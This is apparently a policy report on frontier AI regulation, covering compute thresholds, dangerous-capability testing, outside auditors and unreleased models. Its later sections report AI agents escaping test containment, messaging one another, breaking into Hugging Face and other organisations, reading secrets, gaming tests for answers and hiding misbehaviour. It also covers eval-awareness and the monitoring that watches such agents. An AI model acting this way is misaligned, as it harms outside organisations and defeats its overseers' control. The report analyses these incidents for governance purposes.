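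Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies spend heavily on experiments to find efficient training methods before committing to a long training run. xAI's Grok 4 learned from more data in its initial training than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI's rivals had better training methods.

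A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A year later, a developer could match the model in the table that used 1.8 × 10^26 operations with only 6 × 10^25, which is below the state laws' threshold. After three years, it would need about 6.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too. The new model would be just as dangerous as the original, and many more companies could afford to train it.

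### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from a stronger model's (the teacher's) answers. Suppose a company takes the 70-billion-parameter model in the table and trains it on another trillion tokens written by the trillion-parameter model. By the same formula, this adds 4.2 × 10^23 operations, for a total of about 6.7 × 10^24. The student stays below both thresholds, and SB 53's definition doesn't clearly count the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

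The student usually won't match its teacher at everything, but it may come close on the skills its training data covers. Companies routinely sell smaller, cheaper versions of their leading models. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, for example, probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

New York tried to close this gap with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The clause was probably a response to alarm in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators later removed it. CSIS thinks they probably realized that developers could make small, powerful models in other ways that the clause would miss. It might not have covered even R1, which CSIS calls a distilled model but Epoch describes as DeepSeek's own V3 model with further training.

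It is hard to say how much of the frontier's capability spreads this way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Distillation may have helped, but so may Z.ai's own research and other companies' published methods. Whatever the cause, a regulator that watches only the largest training runs has about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability.

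### Compute spent when the model runs

Developers can also improve results after training by giving a model more compute for each task, so that it can reason for longer before it answers or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

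There is better evidence that run-time compute has weakened the link between training compute and performance. Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because part of their performance comes from the extra compute they use while answering. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the organization's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. The timing does not show how much each contributed to the faster rise.

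None of the thresholds Ansari examined imposes duties based on compute used at run time. A law could hardly add this compute to a model's total, because the total would then depend on how much customers used the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. A billion tasks of that length would use 1.4 × 10^26 operations without making the model any more dangerous.

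The danger depends on how much one user can spend on one harmful task. Cost limits this to some extent, since a criminal has to pay for run-time compute for each task, whereas a developer pays for training once. But this limit is weakening. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any earlier transformative technology. A test of a new model can therefore understate what the same model will do a year later, when users can afford to run it for longer.

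### Naming individual models

The EU addresses some of these gaps by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. For instance, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, mostly on biological data, might be better at designing pathogens than a general model twenty times its size.

Designation depends on what the regulator knows. Developers must notify the Commission about models above the threshold but not about an unusually capable model below it, so officials would have to learn of that model from tests, press reports or whistleblowers, perhaps only after its release. Designation also gives companies less certainty, because they can face new duties for a model after they have planned and paid for it.

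An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given officials a similar power by letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to recommend changes to them each year. Lawmakers therefore keep control of who is covered, but no California official can extend the law to a dangerous small model.

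### Revenue and spending tests

SB 53's revenue test protects small companies from costs they might struggle to bear, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train the most capable model and still have only the lighter duties, while a company with large sales and an unremarkable model trained with 10^26 operations would have the full set.

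Spending is a better indicator, especially if it includes the cost of experiments. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million developing models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the sponsors had DeepSeek in mind. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only about $6 million, but the experiments that led to it seem to have cost far more.

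Anthropic illustrates the advantage of looking at the whole company. According to Epoch, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although most of its models that year were at or below 10^26. A spending test would identify it as a frontier company without measuring any training runs. But the test would not show which of Anthropic's models needed the closest examination, and it would miss a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous capability.

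### Capability tests

The most direct approach is to cover models based on what they can do. The US executive order of June 2026 does this for hacking, using a classified test that the National Security Agency sets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader definition: a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold would rise as the technology improves, and a developer could not escape it by using less compute. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 would count as a frontier model for cyber tasks.

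A moving threshold works better for auditing leading companies than for controlling particular dangers. If a model could automate attacks on hospitals in April 2026, it would still be nearly as dangerous in May 2027, but by then it might be more than a year behind the best models and no longer covered. A fixed capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, does not have this problem.

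Both kinds of capability test do worse than compute on California's criteria. A developer cannot be sure of the result before training, the tests are complicated, and outsiders may be unable to repeat them. The developer also has an interest in a low score. Someone has to choose which models to test, because testing every new model would be impractical.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds use this last point in reply to their critics. They mostly accept that compute is a rough measure of danger, and say that thresholds are meant to produce a short list of models to examine more closely. Ansari takes this view in *Beyond Training*, calling thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot replace checks on how people use a model after training.

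A first filter should err on the side of including too many models. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model may go unexamined. The filter also needs a second stage that can correct its mistakes.

The EU's system fits this description fairly well. Its threshold is low enough to catch most leading models, crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Commission can designate models below it. The defence is much weaker for the US state laws, whose threshold is ten times higher. No state official can extend the law to a model below that threshold, and crossing it does not trigger an official examination. Reviewers appointed by California's governor have recommended a different approach. Their November 2026 proposals, which the governor announced, include baseline standards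 for all AI developers.

Some researchers have suggested raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because ordinary models will eventually cross 10^25 as computing power becomes cheaper. Anthropic's disclosure makes this look risky, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be covered automatically, and the Commission would have to designate the dangerous ones individually.

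## Can tests and outside reviewers establish what a new model can do?

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can rarely prove that the model lacks one. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have drawn it out, or the model may have held back. Outside reviewers can catch some of the developer's mistakes, but in 2026 developers still chose most of their reviewers and had a large say in what those reviewers saw and published.

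### From a threat to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat, such as a novice using a model to make a pathogen. Testers cannot safely try that, so they choose a task that needs similar skills, such as spotting the mistakes in a laboratory procedure for a harmless virus. They score the model's answers and compare the score with a threshold in the developer's safety framework. If the score is over the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model.

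When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, one of the two threats it had to assess was that attackers would use the model to break into computer systems on a larger scale. OpenAI used hacking contests, exercises with known software flaws, and attacks on simulated networks as stand-ins for real attacks. Under its framework, a model counts as "high" risk if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, but no score on those tasks directly shows whether a model does that. OpenAI said in its model report that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was over the threshold, but it treated the model as high risk because it could not rule the possibility out.

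The other threat was that the model would deceive its developers or sabotage safety research while working alone for long periods. OpenAI decided that the model lacked that kind of autonomy and did not need extra safeguards. That decision led to the first complaint under SB 53. OpenAI lacked conclusive evidence about both this threat and hacking, but it was cautious only about hacking.

Low scores are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model fails all *n* runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 30 failures, that is 10 percent. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in *k* independent attempts is:

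1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail every run of a 30-run test more often than not. An attacker who made 100 attempts with it would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why tests lose force as models improve

Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". If a safety framework required stricter safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, the developer could not determine from that result whether the model needed them.

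As models near the limit of what a test can measure, their results also depend more on how analysts fit the curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR staff member, reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent but affected earlier ones less. Britain's AISI has a similar problem with its hacking tests, since two OpenAI tools broke the hardest one in five hours.

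Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR has had to build longer tasks because human contractors mostly needed eight hours or less for its original ones, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If METR paid three professionals to attempt each of 30 tasks that take a working week, the work would total 3,600 hours, or about two years for one person.

Some of those professionals would also fail. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The correction matters more as tasks get longer, because people give up on long tasks more often.

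Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November 2026 METR update. METR's researchers had to score some of the new open-ended tasks themselves. They found none of the models' own test designs useful, so AI cannot yet make up for the shortage of tests. Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work, Newsroom America reported.

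Testers can also underestimate a model because they use it badly. Performance depends on the model's instructions and tools, how many attempts it gets, and how long it can reason. After release, attackers have months to find a better combination. METR found no significant difference between its own set-up and the commercial tools Codex and Claude Code, so the choice of tools may not matter much for software tasks.

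Safeguards are a bigger obstacle. A model that refuses to write attack code will score badly on a hacking test even if it is capable of writing it, so testers need a version that does not refuse. OpenAI had switched off its filters for the July test that ended with its models breaking into Hugging Face. Testing a model's full hacking ability therefore requires very strong containment, which many outside testers would struggle to provide.

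Finally, a model may be "eval-aware", meaning that it recognises it is in a test and behaves differently. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. There is better evidence for this kind of concealment than for models deliberately failing tests of skill, but testers now have to look for both. They also have to look for cheating that makes models seem more skilled at the set tasks than they are. The models that broke into Hugging Face were searching for the answers to their test.

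### How much time and access outside testers get

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. None of the three US state laws requires a developer to disclose how many days outside testers had, so readers of a model report may not know how long the testing behind a reassuring result took. The US government can have up to 30 days with a model under the June executive order. The durations outside reviewers have published for 2026 are mostly for work other than pre-release testing, such as trying to defeat the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents.

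| Review in 2026 | Reviewers | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents (published in March) | One METR employee | Three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring and security systems |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (published in October) | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | Three weeks | Covered monitoring for misaligned behaviour |
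| OpenAI's agents' intrusion into Hugging Face | Three researchers | Six days | Seven agreed questions; no access to the main model involved |

In three weeks, the reviewers found vulnerabilities they described as novel in both reviews of monitoring systems. But showing that no serious flaws remain is much harder than finding one, and one or two people could not have done that in the time.

The Hugging Face investigation was much more constrained. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes it as the only external investigation of the incident. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Because they could not query the main model, they could not rerun the events with small changes to learn what had set off the intrusion.

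Some reviewers check a developer's evidence instead of testing a model themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review takes less time than building new tests and can expose weak reasoning, but it depends on the company providing accurate and complete information.

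In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things that the company would not think to send them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded evaluations are hard to repeat, because a second team cannot check the first team's results without the same access.

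### What an auditor needs

An evaluation examines a model, while an audit examines whether the company does what it has promised and what the law requires. Brundage and colleagues argue that a good audit does both, and that auditors need access to much more than the finished model, including its internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor with this access could check, for example, whether managers had overruled a safety team that wanted to delay a release.

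They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends this as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
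- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

So even the audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the leading companies could miss a determined deception. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing.

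Goyal and colleagues measured how much three resources contribute to an audit: access to the model's internals, data (the number of questions an auditor may ask the model) and compute. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that they trained to reach the correct finding from whatever information the auditor could see. Compute here means the size of the probe. They varied the three resources and recorded the best result for each combination.

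| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer passing off the answer to one question as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially the layers nearest the input |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer; more questions and a larger probe helped modestly |

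The differences make sense because an auditor can measure unequal treatment by comparing many outputs, without knowing how the model produced them. But a substituted answer can look plausible, and signs that the model was responding to something else are probably easiest to see in the layers nearest the input. More access did not always help the probe detect kinds of lies absent from its training data, but using a larger probe still helped.

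If a company refuses to reveal a model's internals, auditors testing for unequal treatment could sometimes reach an equally reliable finding by asking to put ten times as many questions to the model. Extra questions would not make up for the missing access if the auditors suspected the company of manipulating the evidence.

None of the three tasks tests a dangerous capability, and most of the models were tiny. The study also leaves out the largest cost of a hacking or autonomy test, which is running the model for hours or days. It therefore supports negotiating over all the resources together, but it cannot show how much time METR should have had with Claude Opus 5.5.

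### The rules on outside review

No US law yet in force requires a frontier developer to let outsiders test a model before release.

| Rule | Outside review | Can an authority enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional. A large developer must describe its use of outside reviewers in its framework, and their role in each model report | Only the disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as California | Only the disclosure |
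| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year, from 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external evaluation of models with systemic risk, with two exceptions | Indirectly, through the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No |

California's approach relies on embarrassment, because a company that used no outside evaluators has to say so in its model report, where customers and journalists can see it. But another company can name a respected evaluator without revealing that the evaluator had only two days with the model.

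The Illinois duty is the strongest of the US rules because a developer cannot decline the audit. But an annual audit is too slow for models that change every few months. A compliance audit also does not replace a test of the model. Suppose Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company, promises strict safeguards only for a model that can design a new pathogen without human help. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield had kept its promise even if its latest model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

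Under the EU Code, independent experts must evaluate a model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. The first exception avoids repeating evaluations unnecessarily for minor updates. The second is more worrying because developers can use it more often when evaluators are scarce. A developer that has not signed the Code can try to satisfy the AI Act another way.

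The White House deadline is the earliest. On 3 December the administration published dates that its SI Force had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

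Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone had examined a model. Still, no statute has yet brought outside reviewers into companies, and the agreement could do so a year before the Illinois audits begin.

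### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

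The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets. This is a real difficulty, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. For instance, a new training method might explain both why a model is capable and why its behaviour is hard to predict.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before already chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could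 tell readers when it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that laboratories already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent, so terms evidently vary.

Inexperienced evaluators can make mistakes, but giving companies a right of approval is an excessive remedy. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, which would deal with most honest mistakes.

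METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic is the best test so far of how outside review works for an experienced evaluator. Anthropic said it made heavy redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

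The result was better than nothing, but readers had to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of its reasons. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, which is a reason for other experts to examine it.

A reviewer can make redactions easier to trust by assessing them publicly. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed how much the company had cut and whether its stated reasons were good. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary. A regulator with the full text could act on findings withheld from the public, which would reduce the harm from redactions if it had staff who understood the evidence.

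### Too few auditors, and who pays them

The most practical objection to mandatory review is that too few people can do it. If each of the six companies in the White House agreement wanted an embedded team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people with rare technical skills, whom the companies also compete to hire.

But reviewers do not all need the same skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while traditional auditors know how to check records and internal controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia to cover the full range, and that the field set up a tiered accreditation scheme. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks,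 and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. These steps could increase the supply of reviewers over several years, but not by 31 December.

A rushed search for auditors could also produce favourable reports of little value. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then approve its own work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

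Payment is the hardest conflict of interest to remove. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and a developer that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that evaluation should not work this way.

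Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. None of these measures changes who pays the auditors. A levy on developers, with a regulator assigning the auditors, would change that, but it would also give officials more influence over the results.

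Influence over testers is a concern even when the government does the testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Government testers do not depend on developers for contracts, but they may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the president or a company he favours.

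Developers worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Secrets could also leak through attacks on evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they obtained no sensitive information.

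The proposed precautions also have drawbacks. A ban on working at two laboratories would worsen the shortage of evaluators, as would a waiting period between assignments. Constant observation could discourage employees from telling an evaluator about a problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower precaution, in which companies show their most sensitive material to only a few evaluators, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements.

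## Do the rules reach models that have not been released?

Existing rules only partly cover unreleased models. Most legal duties begin when a developer releases a model, although California and the EU require some precautions earlier. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The European Commission is considering whether the AI Act applies to those break-ins.

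### Why duties begin at release

Release is a convenient point for a law to impose duties because outsiders can see when it happens, the model has largely stopped changing, and people outside the company can start to misuse it. A public report on a half-trained model might be out of date within days. Governments have also long regulated products at the point of sale, because prototypes rarely hurt anyone outside the factory.

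A frontier model can do harm before it is released. Thieves can steal its weights, which are just as useful to them before release. The model can cause an accident during testing. Its developer can also use it to build the next model, and a hidden flaw could pass from one to the other before anyone outside the company has examined either.

Some models are never released, so a duty that begins at release never applies to them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to one such model, a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use.

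### What happened at OpenAI

Starting about two months before the break-in, during training in May and June, copies of the research model found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant the messages were. They fixed the faults they knew about and testing resumed. Within a week, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

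The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the events had not affected its customers' data.

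OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that one cause was that the agents kept working on tasks that might have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That finding may reflect hindsight, since the company improved its monitors during the investigation. But it had already been using such monitoring on most of its internal coding work, and had not extended it to these tests.

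### What happened at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

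In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, including one at a security company. In the third, an internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the intrusion.

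In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly reasoned that they were in a simulation. In September it judged that the models had been misaligned. They tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the test. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

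Government testers have had a similar problem. On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

These cases show a weakness in incident-reporting rules, even broad ones. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner. A report filed in July would have given officials an explanation that Anthropic withdrew in September. A law would also need to require developers to search their test records and correct earlier reports.

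### Does the EU AI Act apply during testing?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

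The legal difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

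A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted part of this. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

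The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better than its wording. A company normally places a product on the market by supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face. The reading is also odd because it gives a developer with poor containment no duty to improve it until a model escapes, whereas laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow containment rules from the start.

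The Commission may have a better argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This argument is fairly strong for a model the company later sold, such as Mythos 5, but weaker for OpenAI's research model, which the definition may permanently exclude.

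Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, by copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If any of the partners that received GPT-5.6 in June were in the EU, OpenAI would struggle to describe that model as a prototype.

Timing may help the companies. All the known break-ins took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had already applied for a year by then, but the companies could argue that a fine would punish them retroactively.

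On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies, so it has not yet found that either broke the law.

General laws apply whether or not a model has been released. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, a case the company calls completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. But legislators wrote computer-crime laws with human hackers in mind, and a court may have to decide whose intentions count when no person directed the attack.

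### What developers must do before release

The table compares the main duties of a large developer that is training a model above both compute thresholds and has signed the EU Code.

| Stage | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Safety framework already public | Notice to the Commission, with a framework due four weeks later |
| Training continues | Compliance with the framework | Lighter tests at points the developer has chosen |
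| Company uses the model itself | Review before extensive use; regular risk summaries to Cal OES | Continuing risk assessment, security and incident reporting |
| Release | Public model report | Full risk assessment and a model report for the AI Office |
| No release ever | No model report | Unclear whether the Act applies |

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, through the framework and the risk summaries that developers send to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. But the summaries are confidential, Cal OES cannot order a developer to change anything in response, and the developer decides how thorough the underlying assessment is.

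The summaries may also arrive too late. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May and were inside Hugging Face by 11 July, about six and a half weeks later. A company that reports every three months could send one summary before such a problem begins and the next after it is over.

The EU Code requires more of a developer that intends to sell its model, but the developer only has to submit the full model report before release. Suppose Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company, finishes a model in March, gives it to its engineers, and puts it on sale in September. Its most capable model could be writing the company's code for six months before the AI Office receives a report on it.

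Some proposals would regulate containment directly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking to add model containment language to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, but the bill's public record does not show that one did.

Even some people who are wary of regulation support containment rules. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to rely on existing laws for AI applications but considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals. He would also require developers to monitor their agents for unauthorised activity and to report serious incidents involving internal models. He notes that in September another internal OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration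 to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards only weeks before, which suggests that a developer's own fixes are not always enough.

### When AI helps to build its successor

The most important internal use of a frontier model may be AI research. If a company's models do much of the work of building better ones, capability could advance a long way before the public sees any of it. In the extreme case, often called *recursive self-improvement*, each AI system makes a better one with little human help.

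Outsiders' knowledge of unreleased models depends mostly on what companies choose to share. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of misaligned behaviour by AI agents working inside the companies.

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to SiliconANGLE, the company thinks recursive self-improvement may start to become an issue at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it had not reached that point, though it was less confident of this than before.

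*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR was allowed to read. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

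METR concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it did not account for how much AI could speed up the work before fully automating it.

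Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than its private analysis supported. That matters even though the gap between 1.97 and two is too small to be important by itself. The public answer probably did not break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the company's private central estimate was also below two. But readers of the public report could not have known how close the judgment was.

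On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, which requires the company to either observe or expect a doubling in the pace of research. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so it still had not said that its current models had doubled the pace.

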